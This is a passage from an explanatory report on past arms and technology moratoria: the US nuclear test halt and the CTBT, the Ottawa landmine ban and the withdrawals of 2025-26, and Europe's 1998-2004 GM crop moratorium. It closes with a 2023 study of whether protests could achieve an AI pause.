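President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed it into law in October 1992. *Bush signs nuclear test moratorium* (Cornwell, 1992) reports that Democrats had attached it to a bill funding the Supercollider, an $8 billion physics project in Texas. Bush badly wanted the money for his home state, with an election a month away. He lost the election, and his successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt and used none of the 15 tests the law allowed.

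Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, credits the law to a long campaign that American Peace Test sparked. But activists had been lobbying since the 1980s, and the Senate agreed only after the Soviet Union had stopped testing and then collapsed. With no Soviet tests to match, American testing would probably have declined even without the campaign. It is less likely that Congress would have set a deadline for ending it against the president's wishes. The campaign's main contribution was probably a group of allies in Congress who had already voted for a halt and were ready to try again. The Kazakh protesters may also deserve some credit for the American law, because they helped stop the Soviet tests.

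### A treaty that is not in force

Talks on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994. Many governments without nuclear weapons wanted one, and they had leverage because the treaty in which they had promised not to build such weapons came up for renewal in 1995. China and France insisted on carrying out some final tests first. The Geneva conference could act only by consensus, and Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that the talks ended without consensus in August 1996 because India objected. Supporters instead took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. Clinton signed it on 24 September with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

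The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The five original nuclear powers interpret this as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can still simulate explosions on computers and carry out subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. The treaty does not limit how many weapons a country builds.

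The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors during the talks, have ratified it. This rule ensured that the treaty would bind every country able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified. Nine of the 44 had not: the five non-ratifying countries in the table below, plus Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel.

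| Country | Last known test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |

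The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by a vote of 51 to 48. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its aging warheads. Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification in 2023. It remains a signatory, and President Vladimir Putin has said it would test only if the United States did so first.

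### The dispute since 2025

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is in charge of testing warheads, and that some people thought he meant missiles. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not make clear which he meant.

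The law allows the president to resume explosive tests. Congress wrote the 1992 ban so that it would end if another country tested after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. Since then, the American halt has depended mostly on presidents choosing to keep it.

In early 2026 the administration accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive. Von Hippel and colleagues say that the United States has also accused Russia of small tests without providing evidence. On-site inspections could settle such questions, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

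As of September 2026, the administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association, which believes the White House is still exploring the option. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the blast imitated a muffled nuclear explosion, a way of hiding tests that worried American negotiators in 1959. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

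### Why this halt has lasted

The moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three years, while the United States and Russia have now gone more than thirty years without a known test. One difference is better monitoring. A government that trusts the monitoring has less reason to test out of fear that its rivals are cheating. As early as 1979, instruments in Norway detected a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits such advances with helping negotiators agree on the 1996 treaty.

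But the first moratorium ended when Khrushchev openly resumed testing, and even the best seismometers would not have stopped him. Monitoring can therefore explain why governments have not secretly carried out large tests since the 1990s, but not why they have refrained from testing openly.

The end of the Cold War explains the timing better. The first halt collapsed during a confrontation over Berlin, whereas the second began as the Soviet Union was falling apart. Relations have since become hostile again, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Neither side has resumed test explosions, so something besides good relations must be sustaining the halt.

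The nuclear powers also need tests much less than they used to. In 1986, Gorbachev argued that countries could not upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). The United States has since spent heavily on supercomputers, giant lasers and subcritical experiments that let its laboratories maintain and modify warheads without exploding them. It also has data from more than a thousand past tests, over half the world total. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) said that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

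The United States therefore gains more from the halt than it gives up, and a country with less test data has more reason to break it. China has conducted only about 45 tests and is expanding its arsenal quickly. It would bear most of the blame if it openly tested first, but an American test would give it an excuse to test.

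## The landmine ban of 1997 and the withdrawals since 2025

The 1996 nuclear test ban cannot take effect until several reluctant governments ratify it. Campaigners against landmines avoided that problem by helping to write a treaty that did not need the consent of the great powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and it took effect 15 months later. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries that feared a Russian attack withdrew in 2025 and 2026.

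### What the mines did

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or catches a tripwire. Armies lay them to slow an attack, or to stop enemy soldiers from removing antitank mines. Small ones usually tear off a foot or lower leg and drive dirt deep into the wound. Larger ones throw out metal fragments that can kill several people at once. A mine can stay live for decades after a war ends and injure whoever walks over it.

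By the early 1990s, armies and rebels had mined much of Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique, often without keeping maps. About one in 236 Cambodians had lost a limb. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month worldwide. A mine cost as little as $3 to make and hundreds of dollars to remove.

Nobody knew how many landmines there were. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) repeats the Norwegian Nobel Committee's figure of probably more than 100 million, but the US State Department soon lowered its own estimate to 60 to 70 million. The case for a ban rested more on casualties, which hospitals could count, than on the number of mines.

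### Six organizations and a single demand

In October 1992 six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They were Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) from Britain, and three American groups, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some fitted artificial legs or cleared minefields and so knew more about the harm than most governments did. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign. Each group chose its own tactics, but all demanded an end to the use, production, stockpiling and trade of antipersonnel mines.

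The campaign found elite allies early. Senator Patrick Leahy worked with the American veterans and got Congress to pass a one-year halt on US exports of the mines in 1992, which it later extended. In 1993 the French government, under pressure from Handicap International, asked the United Nations for a conference to review the existing rules on mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which usually avoids public campaigns, called for a total ban in 1994. Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995.

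### From a weak protocol to Ottawa

The existing rules were in a 1980 protocol to a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol required armies to avoid using mines indiscriminately, but it did not cover civil wars, which produced many of the victims. The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. Campaigners brought petitions with about 1.7 million signatures, but the conference worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban.

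The delegates agreed on a revised protocol in May 1996. It covered civil wars and required antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The protocol was only a small concession to the campaigners, since governments could still make, keep and use the mines and could take nine years to meet some of the requirements.

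The talks did let the campaigners meet governments that supported a ban. The campaigners publicized a growing list of these governments, which had about 40 names by the end of the talks. Canada then offered to host a meeting of like-minded states.

In October 1996, 50 states attended a meeting in Ottawa as participants and 24 as observers. Governments chose their own status, but full participants had to endorse the aim of a ban, so opponents could watch but not weaken the final declaration. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting everyone back within fourteen months to sign a treaty. Many diplomats were annoyed because no text existed and he had not cleared the deadline with the major powers.

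Austria drafted a treaty, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels in the first half of 1997. The United States at first preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where India had just blocked the test ban. Russia and China were members, so a ban agreed there would have covered the largest stockpiles. But the conference also required consensus, and in 1997 its members could not even agree to start negotiating on mines.

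The final talks opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The rules allowed two-thirds of the participating governments to adopt a text, so no single country had a veto. Campaigners attended as observers and told reporters which delegations were trying to weaken the draft. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. A few weeks later the Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the ICBL and Williams, saying they had turned a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality".

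The 122 countries signed in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any 40 countries, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Canada's Library of Parliament, which Global Rift quotes, calls this "the fastest entry into force ever for a multilateral arms-related treaty". The members promised:

- never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, "under any circumstances"
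- to destroy their stockpiles within four years, apart from a few mines for training
- to clear their mined land within ten years, although they can ask for more time
- to report on their progress every year

The treaty left antitank mines legal, along with mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. It has no inspectorate to verify compliance, but members can ask each other for explanations and send a fact-finding mission. Campaigners have partly filled this gap since 1999 by publishing an annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*. Most statistics on mines therefore come from the campaign that wanted the ban, though it has also been quick to publish bad news.

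Governments that want a ban can write a strict treaty quickly if they don't have to satisfy those that oppose it, but the opponents then stay out. The landmine treaty was still useful because dozens of its members owned mines or had minefields to clear. The same approach would achieve much less against an activity that only two or three countries carry out, if those countries refused to sign. Campaigners later tried this approach for weapons that use AI to select their targets.

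### Why the United States refused

In 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, before most other leaders did. In June 1997, a majority of senators co-sponsored a bill to stop new American deployments of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, mainly because of Korea. Seoul is about 30 miles from the border with North Korea, and American commanders wanted minefields to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived.

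The United States joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years before parts of the ban applied, a right to withdraw during a war, and a definition that would exempt the antipersonnel mines it packaged with antitank mines. Campaigners answered with the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". Some American allies were willing to compromise, but too few to change the text. On 17 September the American delegation withdrew its proposals, and Clinton announced that he would not sign.

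Korea was a real concern but probably not the only reason Clinton didn't sign. The minefields along the border belonged mostly to South Korea, which was not joining the treaty either, so they would have stayed in place. The request about antitank mines was not specific to Korea, since the Pentagon planned to use those systems anywhere. Clinton also had little reason to sign over his generals' objections, because he would then have struggled to get the treaty through the Senate. Kennedy had won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963 by promising more underground tests, but the other governments at Oslo would not allow an equivalent bargain.

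American policy has moved back and forth since then. Presidents Obama and Biden limited American use of the mines to Korea, and President Trump loosened the limits. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty.

### How a normal weapon became a shameful one

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price asked how private groups could change which weapons governments considered legitimate. Most theories of security policy at the time assumed that states decided this for themselves according to military need.

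According to Price, campaigners first turned mines into an issue by collecting and publishing evidence about victims, which made a routine weapon look like a humanitarian emergency. They spread the evidence through international networks that reached into foreign ministries. They also attached the new demand to rules people already accepted, a technique Price calls "grafting". Armies were not supposed to attack civilians, and most governments had already rejected poison gas. Campaigners argued that mines belonged in the same category because a mine explodes no matter who steps on it.

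They then reversed the burden of proof. Normally someone who wants to ban a weapon has to show that armies can manage without it, but by the mid-1990s officials were having to explain in public why they needed antipersonnel mines, and many did it badly. The Red Cross helped in 1996 by publishing a study of 26 conflicts, in which a retired British officer concluded that the mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the forces in the Gulf War, told Clinton in a newspaper advertisement that a ban would be militarily responsible. Once many governments had changed sides, others followed to avoid being seen as holdouts.

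This fits Knopf's view that moral argument was the main influence on the landmine ban, though the low military value of mines also made the ban possible. Canada, Austria and Norway faced no likely invasion in 1997, and it is easier for governments to accept moral pressure to give up a weapon they barely need. But the same governments had kept mines for decades, and most had been content to regulate them rather than ban them, until a campaign made them consider the question. Where officials believed they did need mines, as in Washington, the same arguments failed.

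In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) compares the landmine campaign with others, including those against nuclear weapons. He concludes that success depends on uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. The landmine campaign had all four. The end of the Cold War had left armies unsure what they were preparing for, and mines were easier to present as a humanitarian problem than missiles were.

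### Whether it was a grassroots campaign

People who took part in the campaign often describe the landmine ban as a victory of ordinary people over the generals. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams says the treaty showed that "small and middle powers can work together with civil society". Florini, a scholar of transnational activism, goes further and says that civil society had, for the first time, organized a security treaty over the objections of the major military powers.

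Williams's version is more accurate because it includes the governments. By 1997 more than a thousand organizations belonged to the ICBL, but no march against landmines ever drew a crowd comparable to the one in Central Park in 1982. Most of the daily work fell to a small number of lawyers, doctors, deminers and lobbyists who could discuss draft articles with diplomats. The Red Cross supplied medical data and military arguments. Canada set the deadline, Austria wrote the text, and Norway and South Africa ran the Oslo talks.

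Survivors such as Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, had a special part in the campaign. He went to conferences in his wheelchair, where diplomats found it hard to defend the weapon in front of him, and he accepted the Nobel Prize on the campaign's behalf. The wider public contributed petitions, donations and votes. Press attention rose sharply after Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. Her death the day before the Oslo talks opened probably made it harder for the British government to support a weaker text, though it had already come out for a ban that May.

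The landmine campaign seems to have made more difference than any of the nuclear campaigns. When the ICBL began in 1992, no government was working for a complete ban, and the official talks produced only the protocol of 1996. Without the campaign, Axworthy would have had no list of friendly states to invite, and a total ban by 1999 would have been very unlikely. However, most of this influence came from expert organizations and their allies in government. Mass pressure mattered less than in the campaign against fallout, and far less than in Kazakhstan.

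### What the ban achieved

According to Global Rift, which draws on the 2026 *Landmine Monitor*, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles. Thirty-two treaty members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Clearance continues, though slowly. In 2025, deminers destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometers, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

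The monitors recorded a fall from about 25 casualties a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, the lowest figure so far. Casualties then rose because of wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Ukraine. In 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, about 19 a day and the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the victims were civilians. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country.

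These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and antitank mines, which the treaty does not cover. Many of the newer mines are made by rebel groups, which cannot sign a treaty between states. Record-keeping has also improved since 1999, so the early figures probably miss more victims than the recent ones, and the real fall up to 2013 was likely steeper than it looks. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in 2025, after its war had mostly ended, because families were going home to mined land. The totals also cannot show how many mines were never laid because of the ban.

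The treaty's effect on countries that did not join varies. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared, and several non-members, including India, Israel and South Korea, announced halts to exports. The United States has used hardly any since the Gulf War of 1991. The stigma may be part of the reason, though American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly hunting insurgents and had little use for minefields. Russia laid mines in Chechnya, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the monitoring began, so Global Rift is too generous when it writes that for years the major holdouts largely avoided using them. The norm seems to have restrained governments that cared about their reputation with the treaty's members and were not fighting for territory.

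### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern edge. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. Latvia's parliament voted first, in mid-April, and the other four parliaments followed by the end of June.

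| Country | Joined | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 | February 2026 |

No country had left the treaty before 2025. The withdrawals since then are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The departing governments broke no rules, since any member can leave by giving six months' notice and an explanation.

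Ukraine had no such option, because if a country is at war when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* notes that Switzerland decided to object to it in October 2025. The objectors have the better legal case, because the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and its rule on wartime withdrawal was written for exactly this situation. If a member could suspend its duties whenever an enemy invaded, the ban would apply only in peacetime, when armies have little reason to lay mines.

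Ukraine's position is easier to understand than its legal argument. Its foreign ministry says that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may be contaminated. Ukraine had never finished destroying the stockpile it inherited from the Soviet Union, and still held more than three million mines when Russia invaded in 2022. The monitors found that Ukrainian forces have been using antipersonnel mines too.

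As of December 2026 the treaty has 162 members, down from 166 a year earlier, even though Lebanon joined in that time. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls the withdrawals a "historic first". Abramson reports plans to produce mines in Finland, Lithuania and Poland, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) described Europe in late November as planning for antipersonnel mines again. Estonia's defense minister, however, said when the withdrawal was first proposed that he had no plans to make, store or use them.

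### A ban under threat

Supporters of withdrawal argue that mines let a small army hold a long border. Finland's border with Russia is more than 800 miles long, and Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. But those minefields mixed antipersonnel with antitank mines, and Russian artillery and drones covered them, so it is hard to say how much the antipersonnel mines contributed. The treaty bans only antipersonnel mines, so the five countries could already lay antitank mines. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the *Landmine Monitor*, says that if they do use antipersonnel mines, clearing their own land could take decades.

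Whichever side is right about the military value of landmines, the five governments thought it had risen, and they left the treaty. They had joined between 2003 and 2012, when war with Russia looked remote. Finland had stayed out until 2012 because of its border with Russia. So it may be wrong to say that the norm broke down in these countries, because following it had required little of them until 2022. The votes also suggest that the treaty had few defenders at home. The campaign had succeeded by persuading diplomats, and it had not created many voters who would punish a legislator for supporting withdrawal.

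The rule on wartime withdrawal may have hurried the countries that left. It is meant to stop members from dropping the ban as soon as fighting starts, but Ukraine's difficulties made it obvious to governments expecting an invasion that they had to leave beforehand. Making a ban stricter in wartime therefore gives threatened members more reason to leave in peacetime.

Fear of Russia was not enough on its own to make a country withdraw, since Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO but has stayed in the treaty. Mines would be less useful to Norway than to Finland because its border with Russia is much shorter. But Norway also hosted the talks that produced the treaty and has spent heavily on mine clearance since, so leaving would embarrass its government more than it embarrassed Latvia's.

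The ban has also left the departing countries with fewer mines than they would otherwise have had. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million to comply with it, and they must now make or buy replacements.

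## Genetically modified crops: Europe's moratorium of 1998 to 2004

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crop or food, although no law required it to stop. European protesters brought about this halt even though the crops were a fast-growing business backed by large corporations and the US government. By contrast, most of the governments that gave up landmines barely needed them, and few companies made much money from them. Approvals of genetically modified crops resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow hardly any.

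### Soya and mad cows

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, often from another species. The first GM crops on sale were designed to help farmers and offered shoppers very little. Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, sold soya that survived the company's own weedkiller. The Swiss company Novartis sold maize that made Bt, an insecticidal protein normally found in soil bacteria.

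The laboratory rules of the 1970s covered experiments, so in 1990 the EU wrote separate rules for planting and selling modified organisms. It approved 18 products under these rules between 1991 and 1998. Only Denmark, Greece and Austria consistently opposed GM products throughout the decade, according to researchers quoted in FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005).

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". It had told the public for years that beef was safe. That autumn the first American cargoes of modified soya reached European ports, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Soya was used in bread, margarine, chocolate and many other foods, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the modified kind. People already distrusted official assurances about food because of BSE, though the disease had nothing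 to do with genetic modification.

Public opposition grew quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

### Fields and supermarkets

The protests were small and theatrical. Activists blocked ships carrying soya, dressed as superheroes to occupy a Monsanto office, and took off their clothes at the World Food Summit. No GM protest of the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, but the coalition was broad and included environmentalists, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers.

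Some activists also destroyed crops in trial fields. Of 50 such actions in Britain, activists carried out 33 in secret, because they aimed to make trials expensive rather than to attract television coverage. Guarding one later trial of modified wheat cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the moratorium must have caused part of that decline, since companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

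The campaign against supermarkets probably mattered more. Shoppers could boycott a supermarket but not Monsanto, which sold to farmers. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to customers and lobbied journalists. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, abandoned GM ingredients, and by the spring of 1999 other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers had done the same. Retailers lost almost nothing by dropping these ingredients, because modified soya made food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, to little effect.

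Murphy and Levidow, in *Introduction*, write that protests made retailers drop GM ingredients and that politicians then imposed a moratorium to regain control. This is broadly right, but some governments acted before most retailers did. In 1997 member states began to ban products that the EU had already approved. Emmott, in *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs*, lists Austrian and Luxembourg bans on the Novartis maize, and quotes the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announcing in July 1998 a two-year moratorium on modified plants that can cross with other species, such as oilseed rape. So the retailers seem to have strengthened a shift that had already begun. They also made it easier for ministers to refuse approvals, because there was little market left to lose.

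### How to halt approvals without a law

A modified crop was illegal in Europe until the EU approved it, so opponents only had to prevent a decision. The procedure gave them several chances:

1. A company applied to one national government, which assessed the crop and sent a favorable opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive.
2. If another government objected, a committee of member states voted. Approval needed 62 of 87 weighted votes.
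3. If the committee could not agree, the question went to ministers in the Council, who needed the same majority.
4. If the ministers also failed to decide, the Commission was supposed to approve the crop itself.

The Commission had used this last power in January 1997 to approve the Novartis maize, although few governments supported it. The reaction, including the national bans, made the Commission reluctant to do so again. In October 1998 the EU approved two modified carnations, which GMWatch (2004) lists as the last live GM plants approved before the halt.

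EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999. Several governments wanted to announce a moratorium, but BioWorld reported that the EU had no power to impose one, so they put formal declarations in the minutes. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg promised to have new authorizations suspended until the Commission proposed, and the EU adopted, rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The five had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block an approval. Seven more governments promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", according to eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

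The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (quoted in Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999). A Commission spokesman told The Independent that the declaration would describe current practice, because "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The British government objected that the plan broke European law.

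The halt depended on the Commission as well as on votes, because the Commission had a duty to act when ministers were deadlocked and chose not to. It also did not challenge the national bans in court. EU scientists found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two types of maize, but the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said she would rather avoid taking governments to court while the rules were being revised, according to a Reuters report carried by IATP.

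The public deserves much of the credit for the moratorium. Both declarations cite public confidence or public concern as a reason. France had sponsored the Novartis maize in Brussels, but two years after the Commission approved it, France was leading the call for a halt. Protectionism is a poor explanation, since European seed companies also lost business. The campaigners did benefit from two circumstances they had not created. BSE had destroyed trust in food regulators, and Green parties had entered government in France and Germany, where they held the environment ministries. Without either, the campaigners might have won only labelling rules.

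### The end of the halt

Officials told edie's *EU* in 1999 that approvals would probably resume in about two years, once a new directive was in force, but it took almost five. The new directive limited approvals to ten years, let authorities consider ethics and created a public register. It also began phasing out the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists used as markers, as Just Food reported. DW's *New Rules for Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) noted that the directive did little to speed up the approvals that Monsanto, Aventis and DuPont were waiting for.

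By March 2003 the Commission had 19 applications, ten of them for cultivation, according to Times Higher Education (2003). Several governments said they would approve nothing before the labelling and tracing rules became law, the same condition the five had set in 1999. The EU adopted those rules later in 2003. They require a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is GM, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

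Once the labels were in place, the Commission used its power again. On 19 May 2004 it approved a sweetcorn called Bt-11 as food, after both the committee and the Council failed to reach a decision. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* called it the first new approval since mid-1998. The halt's opponents in the Council still lacked the votes to end it, but it ended because the Commission no longer waited when there was a deadlock.

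The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU's lawyers denied that there was a moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one, at least from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delays", according to the WTO's summary (2006). The panel found unjustified delays for 24 of the 27 products in the case. It also ruled against the national bans, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

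Both sides publicized the ruling as broader than it was. According to InforMEA, the panel treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure and rejected the claim that the halt itself had violated the rules on scientific evidence. It did not decide whether GM food was safe. IISD reports that the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because the Bt-11 approval had already ended it. The complaint may have encouraged the Commission to act in 2004, but the new labelling rules had taken effect only the month before and fit the timing better.

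Trade law did not get the crops into European fields either. LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* reported that 22 member states voted against lifting the national bans in June 2005. The dispute went on for another decade, until the EU let governments opt out. Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 12 June 2014* (2014) describes the agreement to let a state prohibit cultivation for reasons other than health or the environment, such as the effect on its economy. The law took effect in 2015, and 17 countries and four regions used it within months. A government can ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's approval, and the Commission changes the approval if the company does not object.

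An Italian farmer who planted modified maize despite Italy's opt-out challenged this system. He lost in February 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026).

The protesters were thus far more successful at keeping GM crops off European land than out of the food chain. By 2018 farmers in the EU grew about 0.1 million hectares of them, all one kind of maize, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. But the EU still imports large quantities of modified soya to feed its pigs, chickens and cows.

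### Gene editing in 2026

Newer methods can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, or insert a gene from a related plant, without adding foreign DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by the first method counted as GM under the old law. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that exempts many of them. It entered into force in July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says the old rules hold until then.

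The regulation splits gene-edited plants into two groups. A plant with a small number of changes that could have come from ordinary breeding will count as a conventional plant once officials verify this. It will need no risk assessment, and food made from it will need no label. Plants with larger changes stay under the existing GM rules. So do plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides, whatever the size of the change, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These are the two types of crop that started the protests of the 1990s.

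Six governments voted against the regulation in April 2026 and three abstained, according to the Council of the EU. The nine have about a third of the EU's population, just short of the 35 percent needed to block it. None of the five governments that declared the halt in 1999 was among them. Retailers also objected, this time without success. TVC News reported that 376 companies, including the German supermarket group REWE, had signed an open letter calling for transparency and freedom of choice.

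Opponents have challenged the regulation in court. In September 2026 Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to review it, and a group of German organic plant breeders brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. British campaigners had already won a similar case in June, when the High Court ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully by removing mandatory labelling and tracing for gene-edited organisms, as GMWatch's *Review 606* reports.

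### Safety, consent and control

The most common objection to the moratorium is that it ignored the science. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out that the EU's own scientific committees had found many of the blocked products safe. Reviews by national science academies have since found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale are more dangerous to eat than other food. In 1999 the Commission put applications on hold after a laboratory study suggested that Bt maize pollen could kill monarch butterflies, but later field studies found that the risk to them was small.

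Opponents reply that they were asking about more than whether the food was poisonous. SAFE (2026), a European consumer group, says it is "not opposed" to the new gene-editing methods as such but that "consumers have the right to know what they are buying". Others object to patents on seeds and to the power of a few companies over farming. There was also a scientific disagreement about which harms counted. When France proposed approving Bt maize, other governments worried that insects would become resistant to Bt, which many farmers used as a safer alternative to chemical sprays. According to Times Higher Education, supporters answered that the law covered only the product's direct effects.

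The objection is right about eating GM food. The argument from consent is good, but it supports labels better than a halt, since people can read a label and decide for themselves. The arguments about farming are harder to answer with a label, because insects and pollen move between fields. A halt while the EU wrote labelling rules was defensible on those grounds. The national bans on products the EU had already approved are harder to defend, because the governments had no proper risk assessments to support them.

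The protesters stopped an industry even though they had no disaster to point to and most experts disagreed with them, which makes the case a more striking example of what public pressure can achieve.

### What Harrison made of it for AI

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, working on a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance, studied the GM protests as a guide for people who wanted an AI pause. Harrison asked whether protests could bring about a pause led by the United States within about five years. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six expert historians and spent ten hours on research about social movements. Harrison disclosed having joined AI protests. A larger weakness is that the study relies on a single campaign, chosen partly because it succeeded, which can show that such a victory is possible but not how likely it is.

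Harrison found some reasons for optimism. The GM campaign had won against a rich industry with small protests, and polls already showed that Americans were worried about AI. But the GM protesters had sympathetic parties in government, while hardly any politician in 2023 supported an AI pause. Harrison thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism and concluded that a pause would be hard to get in the near term.

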